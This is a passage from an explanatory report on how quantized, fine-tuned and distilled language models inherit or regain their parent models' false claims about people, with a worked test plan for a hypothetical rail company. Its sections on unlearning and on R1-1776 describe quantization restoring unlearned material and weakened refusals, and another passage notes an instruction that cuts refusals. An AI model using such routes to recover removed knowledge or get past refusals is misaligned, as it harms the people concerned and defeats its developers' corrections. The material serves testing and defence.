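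At 8 bits the models lost almost nothing, and at 4 bits they usually lost 2 to 6 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that smaller models in a family lose more, but their table barely supports this, since the two Qwen models lost nearly the same amount as each other with bitsandbytes and with AWQ.

The exception is the larger Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 73.1% to 25.2% with 4-bit GPTQ. The paper does not discuss this result and concludes that no loss was severe enough to make quantization impractical. The same quantized model did nearly as well as the original on two-step questions, so it may have kept many of the facts but failed to produce them in the expected form.

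Accuracy on some kinds of facts about people fell by more than the average. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell by less than 3 points overall, but from 59% to 49% on people's mothers and from 63% to 56% on their fathers. Its accuracy on native languages stayed at 94%. Wang and colleagues found that the losses tended to be larger for kinds of facts the model had often got wrong before quantization.

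Quantization occasionally improved recall. On the two-step questions, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 4.45% to 20.94% with GPTQ. Rounding the weights adds no new facts, so the original model had probably stored many of these answers without producing them. A quantized model could likewise give a false answer that the original model had stored but did not give when tested.

### How single answers flip

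Quantization can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit models with quantized versions on seven sets of questions. Average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips.

The two kinds of flip nearly balance, which is surprising because a right answer on a four-option question can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can be corrected in only one way. The explanation is the top margin, Dutta and colleagues' term for the difference in probability between the model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding changes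 an answer more easily when the margin is small. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, this model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly before quantization, and quantization changes 30 of those answers and 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If 27 of the 53 become correct, accuracy falls by only 3 questions, or 0.3 percentage points, although 83 answers have changed.

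The other 26 changes go from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues leave these out of their flip count, partly because users may care less about them. On MMLU, including them would raise the count by 43%. But these changes matter to a person the model makes false claims about. The count also doesn't give an inheritance rate, since it doesn't separately record wrong answers that stayed the same.

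A false belief has a wider margin than the average wrong answer in this test. With Brno at 0.93 and Tampere at 0.02, the margin is 0.91, which is larger than even the average for right answers, so quantization is unlikely to flip the answer. New errors are most likely for people about whom the parent was right by a narrow margin.

The rate also depends on the model and the task. Llama 2 70B flipped 3% to 8% of its answers at 4 bits, and smaller models usually flipped more. The large models flipped only 2% to 4% of their answers on TriviaQA, whose open questions are closer to "Where was Tolvamäki born?", but 12% to 30% on multi-step mathematics problems.

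Developers often report KL divergence, the measure used in distillation, to show how far a quantized model has moved from the original. When Dutta and colleagues tested quantized models on MMLU, ranking them by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking them by flips (a correlation of 0.981). *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines this relation in 802 compressed or disturbed configurations and reports a ratio that held in two pre-registered tests, except on computer code for two new models. A KL divergence figure can help a developer estimate how many answers will change, but not whether the answer about Tolvamäki's birthplace will be one of them.

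### Unlearned knowledge can return

Unlearning provides the clearest evidence that late corrections are fragile. Zhang and colleagues took one model fine-tuned on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels, made each unlearn that text, and then quantized both models. They did the unlearning with gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, each with and without a loss term that protects the model's other knowledge.

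With the extra term, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed the results little. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain rounding, probably because the general sample text they use has little to do with the unlearned material.

In one example, a model scored 99.8 for continuing passages from the novels word for word before unlearning and 13.0 after it. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues report this as 89% retention, relative to the original model's score after 4-bit quantization (85.3). Relative to the unquantized original, retention is 76%. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 before quantization and 13.6 after it, so quantization restores only what a model had already learned.

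They also ran a test on famous people, using Jin and colleagues' benchmark and scores. An increase after quantization means that knowledge has returned.

| Unlearning method | Fill in the blank, before → after 4 bits | Direct question, before → after 4 bits | Question designed to get around unlearning, before → after 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 → 64.6 | 27.6 → 49.3 | 51.2 → 68.6 |
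| Negative preference optimization | 46.2 → 48.9 | 36.1 → 42.7 | 31.8 → 44.0 |
| Refusal training | 76.6 → 66.6 | 25.7 → 47.3 | 34.2 → 66.9 |

The original model, before unlearning or quantization, scored 85.9, 76.4 and 77.7. This test is closer to Tolvamäki's case because the model learned the facts about these people in pretraining, not in recent fine-tuning. The recovery was partial and varied between methods. After refusal training, quantization made the model worse at filling in blanks, but the model answered direct questions much more often, which suggests that rounding weakened the refusals more than the facts. The facts were all true, so the test doesn't show whether a false claim would return the same way.

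Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the size of the changes. Unlearning uses small steps to avoid damaging the model, so most weights should round to the values they had before. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, checked this on the news articles. Unlearning left 83% of the weights exactly as they were, and the average change was 0.00003. They calculated a 4-bit step of 0.268, and 99.94% of the weights then rounded to the same value with or without unlearning. (They set the step from a wider range of weights than the small blocks many methods use, which makes it coarser.)

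At 8 bits, however, 99.0% of the weights also rounded to the same value, yet Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning usually survived. The remaining 1% may be enough to preserve it. A high share of unchanged weights therefore suggests that the old knowledge may return, but does not show that it will.

Quantization can restore unlearned material, but it doesn't always. The later paper *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) accepts Zhang and colleagues' explanation, but its own experiments with ordinary unlearning show almost no recovery at 4 bits. For gradient ascent with ordinary training on the material to be kept, the word-for-word score on the novels was 0.0 both before and after quantization. With the same method, Zhang and colleagues saw the score rise from 0.0 to 17.9 on the novels, and Mishra and Mehreen saw it rise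 from 0.0 to 24.4 on the news articles. Some of the other methods had removed much less in Abitante and colleagues' experiments, which left less to recover, but that can't explain a score that stayed at zero.

### Making a correction large enough

Zhang and colleagues tried to make the changes large enough to survive quantization by raising the learning rate and updating only the parts of the model most closely connected with the text to be forgotten. In the example from the novels, this reduced the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4. It also lowered the model's score from 51.3 to 35.5 on related material it was supposed to keep. The results depended heavily on the settings.

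Abitante and colleagues used LoRA for the unlearning, which tolerates a higher learning rate, and merged the added weights into the model before rounding. In their best case, the model answered no questions about the novels correctly before or after 4-bit quantization. On the news articles, LoRA removed very little even before quantization. Mishra and Mehreen added a penalty that pushes the model's outputs further from the original model's. They report that it helps, but on the news articles their 4-bit models scored 24 to 37 for word-for-word recall with the penalty and 24 without it.

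The rail company could also store a LoRA correction separately at 16 bits, beside the 4-bit weights. Rounding would then not change the correction itself, but the company would still have to test the two together.

### Edits combined with compression

An edit makes a more concentrated change than unlearning, so it might survive quantization better. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made 50 zsRE edits at a time to Llama 3 8B, using MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA, and averaged the results over ten batches. They combined the edits with 4-bit quantization or with pruning, which sets some weights to zero (here 25%), and tried both editing first and compressing first.

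The table shows the edit success rate in the better order and then in the worse one, calculated from the paper's two error measures. The success rate here measures how closely the words of the answer match the intended ones.

| Compression | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 93%, 92% | 99%, 95% | 100%, 92% |
| GPTQ | 84%, 81% | 79%, 43% | 58%, 21% |
| Wanda (pruning) | 95%, 71% | 99%, 96% | 95%, 87% |
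| SparseGPT (pruning) | 91%, 87% | 99%, 96% | 86%, 85% |

AWQ preserved most edits whether the model was edited before or after quantization. GPTQ damaged more of them, and the order could matter a great deal. With fine-tuning, the result was 79% in one order and 43% in the other. Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend editing before GPTQ but after AWQ. Pruning generally worked better before editing. They don't establish why the two quantization methods differ.

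When the researchers compressed the model first, most of the compression methods required them to decompress it for editing and then compress it again, so the final rounding still came after the edit. A builder who edits last will often face the same problem if the file has to go back to 4 bits.

General ability did not reliably indicate whether the edits had survived. For MEMIT with Wanda, MMLU scores were almost identical in both orders, although the edit success rate differed by 24 points. Edits also succeeded less often on reworded questions. Even in the better order, MEMIT's success rate on these was 89% with AWQ and 80% with GPTQ.

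Researchers have since begun designing editing methods for quantized models. *CACHE-UK* (2026) presents one for finance. It states that the usual methods "have not been evaluated under post-training quantization", but Kolbeinsson and colleagues had already tested MEMIT this way.

None of these results show which wrong answer appeared when an edit failed. After fine-tuning, Wen and Zhang usually saw a related answer rather than the original one, but quantization may act differently. Rounding can return many weights to the values they would have had without the correction, so it seems more likely to bring back "Brno". Testing this would only require correcting a set of errors and recording each model's answers before the correction, after it, and after rounding.

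### Refusals that returned in R1-1776

Quantization has also undone later training in a commercial model. Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained a DeepSeek model to answer political questions that the original censored, and called the result R1-1776. In 2025, Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit version Perplexity was serving refused many of those questions again.

This case involves a single model and concerns refusals rather than false beliefs. It still shows that 8-bit quantization can change a model's behaviour, even though the studies of recall and unlearning found little change at that precision. In both this case and the celebrity test, quantization moved the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The model in the celebrity test, which had been trained to refuse, answered more often, while R1-1776, which had been trained to answer, refused. If a developer deals with a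 false accusation by training the model to decline questions about the person, a quantized copy might therefore start repeating the accusation.

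## What a builder can test before release

No published procedure seems to test for inherited errors about people, but researchers have worked out most of the parts for other purposes. The basic idea is to put the same questions to the parent and the derivative, about people whose details somebody has checked, and compare the wrong answers. Suppose the rail company does this for one fact about each of 1,000 people. (Its results below are invented.)

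### Fixing the version

A builder should test the exact file it will release, after merging any LoRA weights and quantizing the model, because either step can change the model's answers. The test should use the finished product's system prompt, sampling settings and search tools. If the builder publishes the weights, it should repeat the test without the prompt and tools, because people who download the model may run it without them.

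The system prompt can determine whether an inherited trait appears. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers used lists of numbers to pass a preference for owls through ten generations of a Qwen model, each trained from a fresh copy of the original. A tenth-generation student showed no sign of the preference with an empty system prompt, so a tester who tried only that prompt would have missed it. But when the researchers added that student's shift in internal vectors to the original model, the preference appeared under the same empty prompt.

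Test settings can also differ from what the tester thinks they are. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside firm had labelled some earlier test runs "without thinking" when the models were reasoning before they answered, because a default had changed. The card also says that when a safety filter blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes answers instead, so a tester who uses a hosted product may be scoring two models. Published error rates can also change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later gave 2%.

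The company also has to know which model is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that on model-sharing sites, naming the parent is optional and nobody verifies it. The paper's method relies on the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples. Models made from that model should inherit some of that increase. Identifying the parent matters most to a company that pays an outside firm to do its fine-tuning and can't see which model the firm started from.

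### Choosing people and checking facts

The list should mix several groups, because errors about them arise in different ways:

- Well-known people, about whom the parent has probably stored a lot.
- Little-known people with a few web pages each, like Tolvamäki, where one copied mistake can dominate.
- People who share a name. If a second Marek Tolvamäki is a dentist in Oulu, a model may give him the engineer's life, or the reverse.
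- People who have already complained about the parent or about a related model.
- Invented people, who show how readily the model makes things up about a name it has never seen.

The company should report results for each group separately. A good average over 900 celebrities would hide a bad result for 100 private people.

Each test question needs an answer that will stay correct. The memory test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses only facts that don't change or questions that specify a date, and Wikipedia has to support every answer. The Wikipedia requirement makes it likely that the model saw the fact in training, but it would exclude many of the people most at risk.

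An answer can be hard to check even when it has several sources. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of short factual questions, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,218 questions that people had written and at least two people had sourced. They removed 101 because the question was ambiguous or its sources disagreed, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers too far apart. Counting sources would not have helped with Tolvamäki, since forty pages give Brno. The company would need a source independent of those pages, such as a birth record or Tolvamäki himself.

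A claim can be true even if no database records it. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850, and counted an answer as a hallucination if neither of two public databases contained it. The hallucination rate was 40.4% for country of citizenship and 89.6% for who had influenced the philosopher. Some of that gap probably reflects real influences that neither database lists, so citizenship is the safer fact to test.

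Accusations are hard to test because the right answer is usually that nothing happened, and no database records that. The company can have a person check each specific allegation the model makes and count it as a failure unless a court record or a reliable news report supports it.

### Six ways to ask

| Form | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Where was Marek Tolvamäki born? | The claim in its plainest form |
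| Paraphrase | Which town does Tolvamäki come from? | Whether the answer depends on the wording |
| Reversed | Which bridge engineers were born in Brno? | Whether the claim comes up when the user hasn't typed his name |
| Leading yes-or-no | Was Tolvamäki born in Brno? | Whether the model agrees with a claim the user suggests |
| Two steps | What is the main language of the city where Tolvamäki was born? | Whether the claim affects other answers |
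| Short biography | Write a short biography of the engineer Marek Tolvamäki. | Claims that nobody thought to ask about |

A leading question needs a control that asks the same question with a different answer suggested. If the derivative agrees 18 times out of 20 that Tolvamäki was born in Brno and 17 times out of 20 that he was born in Gdańsk, it is agreeing with the user, and the result doesn't show whether it retained the Brno claim. The leading question in Senator Blackburn's letter would need a similar control.

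Questions about single facts can also miss mix-ups between people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models could identify which scientist fitted a full description. In the names-only version of the test, the error rate ran from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Many of the errors remained even when the model had correctly answered a separate question about each relevant fact. A derivative could similarly give Tolvamäki's correct birthplace when asked directly but still credit him with another engineer's bridge, an error most likely to show up when the model is asked for a biography.

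### Sampling and coding

The company should sample each question repeatedly to tell stored claims from guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for a date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

With six forms and 20 samples of each, testing 1,000 people requires 120,000 answers per model. Twenty samples are enough to distinguish a consistent "Brno" from scattered guesses, but too few to reliably catch a rare claim. If an accusation appears in 5% of the derivative's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is 64% with 20 samples (1 − 0.95²⁰) and over 99% with 100. The company should therefore take more samples for serious accusations and record every appearance, since a label based on the most common answer would leave out such a rare claim.

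Questions that a model declines need a second test, because a refusal can hide a stored claim. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the benchmark by Haas and colleagues. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions when asked them plainly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding an instruction that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test." Across the models it tested again, refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The rail company could add a similar instruction to the questions its derivative declines. If 18 of 20 forced guesses about Tolvamäki are Brno, the refusal was probably hiding a stored claim. If the guesses scatter, the derivative had little stored about the answer.

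Next, a person or a program has to code the answers. *FactNet* (2026) sorts them into correct, hallucinated and refused after converting dates and units to one format and matching alternative names. Matching names matters for places. Brünn is the German name for Brno, so it counts as the same error, and Tammerfors is the Swedish name for Tampere, so it counts as correct. To get the four outcomes from these three categories, the coder must also check whether a wrong answer matches the parent's.

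Most builders will use another language model as the grader. To find their grader's weak points, Haas and colleagues had it grade each answer ten times with a lot of randomness. They then read the answers whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with correct answers that included extra information, hedged replies, and claims that the information could not be found. One such reply was to a question asking for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán. The rail company could use the same method to choose which answers a person should read.

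The grader should be given the verified answer and should come from a different model family than the parent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each model's own answers to grade other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and it often overrated models from its own company the most. A grader that has also stored "Brno" would pass every derivative that repeats it.

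### The inheritance rate

Suppose the parent has a stable wrong answer for 200 of the 1,000 people and the right answer for the other 800. The company sorts the derivative's responses about those 200 people, then does the same for an unrelated model from another developer.

| Response to the parent's 200 errors | Derivative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Same error | 130 | 30 |
| Right answer | 22 | 96 |
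| Different error | 34 | 52 |
| No answer | 14 | 22 |

inheritance rate = parent errors repeated with the same wrong content / all parent errors

The derivative matches the parent on 130 of 200 people (65%), while the unrelated model matches the parent on 30 (15%). The difference is 100 people, or 50 percentage points.

The match rate for unrelated models is well above zero. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in pairs, using only the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models that came from the same company or shared a basic design. It was also higher between accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

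Models also give matching answers about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had one model invent a concept, write a four-option question about it and name a "correct" answer. Other models then answered the question without seeing which option had been named. They picked the named option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The rate rose to 86% when the first model had written a paragraph about the concept before writing the question, even though the other models didn't see the paragraph. Models picked the named option more often when the question came from their own model family. The named option was often the longest, which explains part of the 86% but not all of it. So even a fabrication about a person can match across models by coincidence.

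These percentages aren't inheritance rates. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong. By their measure, the rail company's derivative would score 130 / (130 + 34) = 79% and the unrelated model 30 / (30 + 52) = 37%. *HalluScore* (2026) uses a looser measure, how often two models hallucinate on the same questions, even if their answers differ. That overlap was 61.6% for two Claude models and 65.8% for two DeepSeek models, and often below 35% for GPT-5 and other models. Open questions about birthplaces have far more possible wrong answers than a four-option test, which should lower the baseline. But if the unrelated model also trained on the forty pages about Tolvamäki, it may well answer Brno too.

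One way to allow for the baseline is to suppose that the derivative inherits each error with probability h and, when it doesn't, makes the same mistake anyway with probability b. Then the inheritance rate is r = h + (1 − h)b, which gives

h = (r − b) / (1 − b) = (0.65 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15) = 59%

This test depends on a good comparison model, which should be about as accurate as the derivative, have had similar fine-tuning, and be truly unrelated to it. On the smaller leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. For comparison, a Llama model that handles images agreed 97% of the time with the text-only Llama model it was apparently built from.

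The baseline matters most for distillation, where the best comparison is the same student before distillation, or a copy trained without the teacher. If a fine-tuned or quantized model repeats an error that was in its parent's weights, the parent is the obvious source, even if other models make the same error. A false accusation by the derivative also does no less harm to the person concerned when three unrelated models make it too.

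The company also needs to run the parent model a second time, because it picked the 200 errors from the first run, and some will have been borderline errors that the parent makes only some of the time. If the parent repeats only 184 of them, the derivative's 65% should be compared with a practical ceiling of 92%. Without the second run, the company would credit fine-tuning with correcting errors that the parent didn't make consistently.

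### What a clean result proves

Now suppose the company is worried about one particular accusation and never sees it. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run hasn't made implausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

If a derived model makes no false accusation in 300 test answers about a person, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accusation rate is 0.99%. A model that made the accusation in 1% of its answers would give 300 clean answers in a row only about 5% of the time. At a rate just under 1%, a service that answers 100,000 questions about the person could still accuse them nearly a thousand times. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean answers.

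The limit's scope depends on what the company sampled. If it sampled 300 answers to one question about one politician, the limit applies to that question, that politician and those settings, and the answers are very little evidence about anyone else. Asking once about each of 300 people drawn at random from a population gives a limit on the rate across that population, but it can't rule out a false belief about any one person.

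Mixed designs are easy to misread. Thirty people with ten answers each make 300 answers, but the answers about one person tend to agree. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ says how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.8, the 300 answers are worth 300 / 8.2, or about 37, and the limit rises from 1% to about 8%. A clean run gives no way to estimate ρ, because every answer is the same, so the cautious choice is to count people. Thirty people with no failures give a limit of 9.5%.

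Rates above zero need a range too. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that the philosopher study also used, gives 58% to 71% for the derivative's 130 out of 200 and 11% to 21% for the unrelated model's 30. These ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain why the derivative repeats more of the parent's errors. If there were only 20 parent errors, and the derivative repeated 13 and the unrelated model 3, the rates would be the same but the ranges would be much closer together, at about 43% to 82% and 5% to 36%.

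### Whether the derivative is worse than its parent

The inheritance rate covers only people the parent got wrong. To see whether the derivative makes more false statements overall, the company can use McNemar's test, a paired test, on all 1,000 people. It compares the number of people only the parent got wrong with the number only the derivative got wrong.

In the table, the derivative no longer makes a false statement about 36 people whom the parent got wrong (it answers correctly for 22 and refuses for 14). Suppose it also makes a false statement about 60 people whom the parent got right. If each of these 96 changes were equally likely to help or hurt, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.02. The derivative would then probably be worse than the parent, with 224 false answers against 200.

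A test that treats the totals as coming from two separate groups of people would miss this. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference between 20.0% and 22.4% could easily be chance. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation in how hard each person is for the model to get right.

However, the test records no change for the 34 people about whom the derivative replaces the old false statement with a new false one. If the parent wrongly linked someone to fraud and the derivative wrongly linked them to theft, the calculation would leave that person out, so the company still has to read those 34 cases. The test also requires one result per person. If the company checks several facts about each person, it should first combine them into a single result, such as whether the model said anything false about that person.

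### Looking inside the model

A builder with the weights can check for some false beliefs without sampling. The simplest check is to read the probabilities of "Brno" and "Tampere" after "Marek Tolvamäki was born in". This can reveal a narrow lead, such as 0.41 to 0.38, that quantization might reverse. Twenty samples can't reliably distinguish such a lead from a tie. The z-score that Cui and colleagues used for Heritage Pie extends this check to whole statements, but it still covers only claims that the tester already has in mind.

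A more ambitious approach looks for whatever training has changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's middle-layer vector from the other's and averaged the results:

difference = vector in the fine-tuned model − vector in the original model

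They then translated the difference into vocabulary tokens, and also scaled it up and added it back to the fine-tuned model as it generated text. For a model trained on false documents about baking, the tokens included "Culinary", and the model wrote recipes even when the prompt had nothing to do with food.

The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent to work out what the training had been about. The agent could ask five questions, and it identified the general subject for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts. A second agent, which could only chat with the models, identified the subject for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details, with the first earning at least four points out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

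The method is poorly suited to inherited errors because subtraction removes whatever the two models share. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for Brno and the second for train tickets. If the parent's vector is (5, 2) and the derivative's is (5.1, 6), the difference is (0.1, 4), which keeps a strong signal for tickets but loses almost all of the signal for Brno. Going back to an earlier version doesn't help either, because the claim came from pretraining and the base model has it too.

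The method is also weak on the kind of fine-tuning that most builders do. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from training on documents that all share one theme. When they mixed equal amounts of ordinary text and false documents, none of the agents could reliably name even the subject of the false documents, and broad chat training left little or no trace. A new false claim about one engineer in a varied dataset would probably not show up in an average over unrelated web pages. The method can expose a large set of false documents on one theme that an outside firm or an earlier builder has added.

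Truth probes test a stated claim in one model, so they can be used on both old and new claims. A high score for "Tolvamäki was born in Brno" would suggest that the derived model represents the claim as true, even if its answers don't state it. But a probe can't check the claim against outside sources such as birth records. Slocum and colleagues found that probes usually classed implanted falsehoods as true, which correctly reflected how the models represented them.

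Fine-tuning on false facts can also bring a probe's scores for ordinary true and false statements closer together, and fine-tuning on an unfamiliar subject such as mathematics can have a similar effect. A cut-off chosen on the parent may then give wrong results on the derivative. A builder can more safely retrain the probe on the derivative, check it on statements whose truth is not in doubt, and compare the score for Brno with the scores for a dozen other towns. Even then, probe scores can help the builder decide which people to ask the model more about, but they aren't enough to rule out false beliefs about anyone.

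### Public benchmarks

Several of the main factual benchmarks include claims about people, though none is devoted to them. In the benchmark by Haas and colleagues, 20% of the 1,000 answers are people's names, and other questions are about details of a person's life, such as the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim's date of birth. Scores have risen quickly, with Google DeepMind (2025) reporting 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

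More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a refusal, and its net score is on a scale from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it didn't get right. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

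A net score of 46 with 68% of questions answered correctly means about 22% were answered wrongly. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and hallucination rate together imply about 59% right and under 5% wrong. The model with more right answers therefore also gave more than four times as many wrong ones. For anyone worried about false statements, the relevant number is the share of all questions answered wrongly, which neither headline measure gives directly.

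A benchmark score can't show whether a model inherited its errors, because it doesn't record which wrong answers the model gave. But the company can run the benchmark's questions about people on both the parent and the derivative and keep the answers. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that older leading models had got wrong, so a typical open parent should make plenty of errors to trace. The company should also watch for leaks, because a derivative could inherit right answers to those 1,000 questions from a parent trained on them and be no more reliable about anybody else. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark was in Qwen3-Max-Instruct's training data.

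Tests in English can also miss errors that a model makes in other languages. *FactNet* found that GPT-4o, now an old model, gave wrong answers to 22.4% of the questions it attempted in the first of three language groups and 44.1% in the third. A company with customers in Finland should test its model on Finnish names and on questions in Finnish, however well the model scores in English.

### People on no list

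A list of a thousand names covers a tiny fraction of those that users might type, so the company can use invented names to estimate how often the derivative fabricates claims about people outside the list. If the company asks leading questions about 1,000 made-up people and the derivative confirms an accusation against 12 of them, real people with similar names face a comparable risk. Varying the names by country and gender would show whether the risk differs between groups.

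Testing with invented names can't reveal a stored error, because each stored error is tied to a particular real name. If the parent learned a false claim about a school caretaker in Turku from a handful of pages, a random sample of names is unlikely to include the caretaker. Searching the parent's training text for accusations might find the claim, but few builders have that text. It helps a little to reverse the question and ask the derivative for people connected with a kind of crime. This brings up names that nobody put on the test list, but it will miss many because of the reversal curse.

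Adding more private people to the test list creates privacy risks. Asking whether a named caretaker committed a crime creates a record linking that person to the crime, and the model's answers may contain more damaging claims. If the company tests through another firm's hosted model, it sends that record to the other firm. It can reduce these risks by running the test on its own computers, asking permission from people who have complained, storing codes instead of full answers, and deleting the text once someone has checked it. To measure fabrication, it can ask about invented people, which exposes no one. Correcting errors by fine-tuning raises a similar concern, because a model trained on a private person's verified birthplace can then repeat it.

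### After a failure

The company should decide before the test which results will stop a release, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. A sensible rule would rank false claims by the harm they could cause. One confirmed false accusation against a real person would hold the release, while a wrong birthplace would go on a list for correction.

The parent model's answer shows whether the error is old or new, which determines the kind of repair it needs. If the product was built in several stages, the builder can find where the answer changed by running the question on the model saved after each stage. After the repair, the builder should repeat the whole test on the final model with the held-back wordings and some new names, because repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes the same 1,000 questions amounts to training it on the test.

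If the repair fails, the company can still release a narrower product. A ticketing assistant doesn't need to write biographies, and a hosted service can block them or look up the facts. Neither measure protects people once the weights are public, so a company planning an open release has to fix the error or withhold the weights.

Either way, the company should tell the parent model's developer about any inherited error, because other builders are starting from the same weights. In the notes it publishes with the derivative, the company can state which kinds of claim about people it tested and how many errors it found, without repeating any accusation. It should also include an address for complaints, because the caretaker in Turku may be the first to notice the claim. The company can then add the name to the list for the next release.
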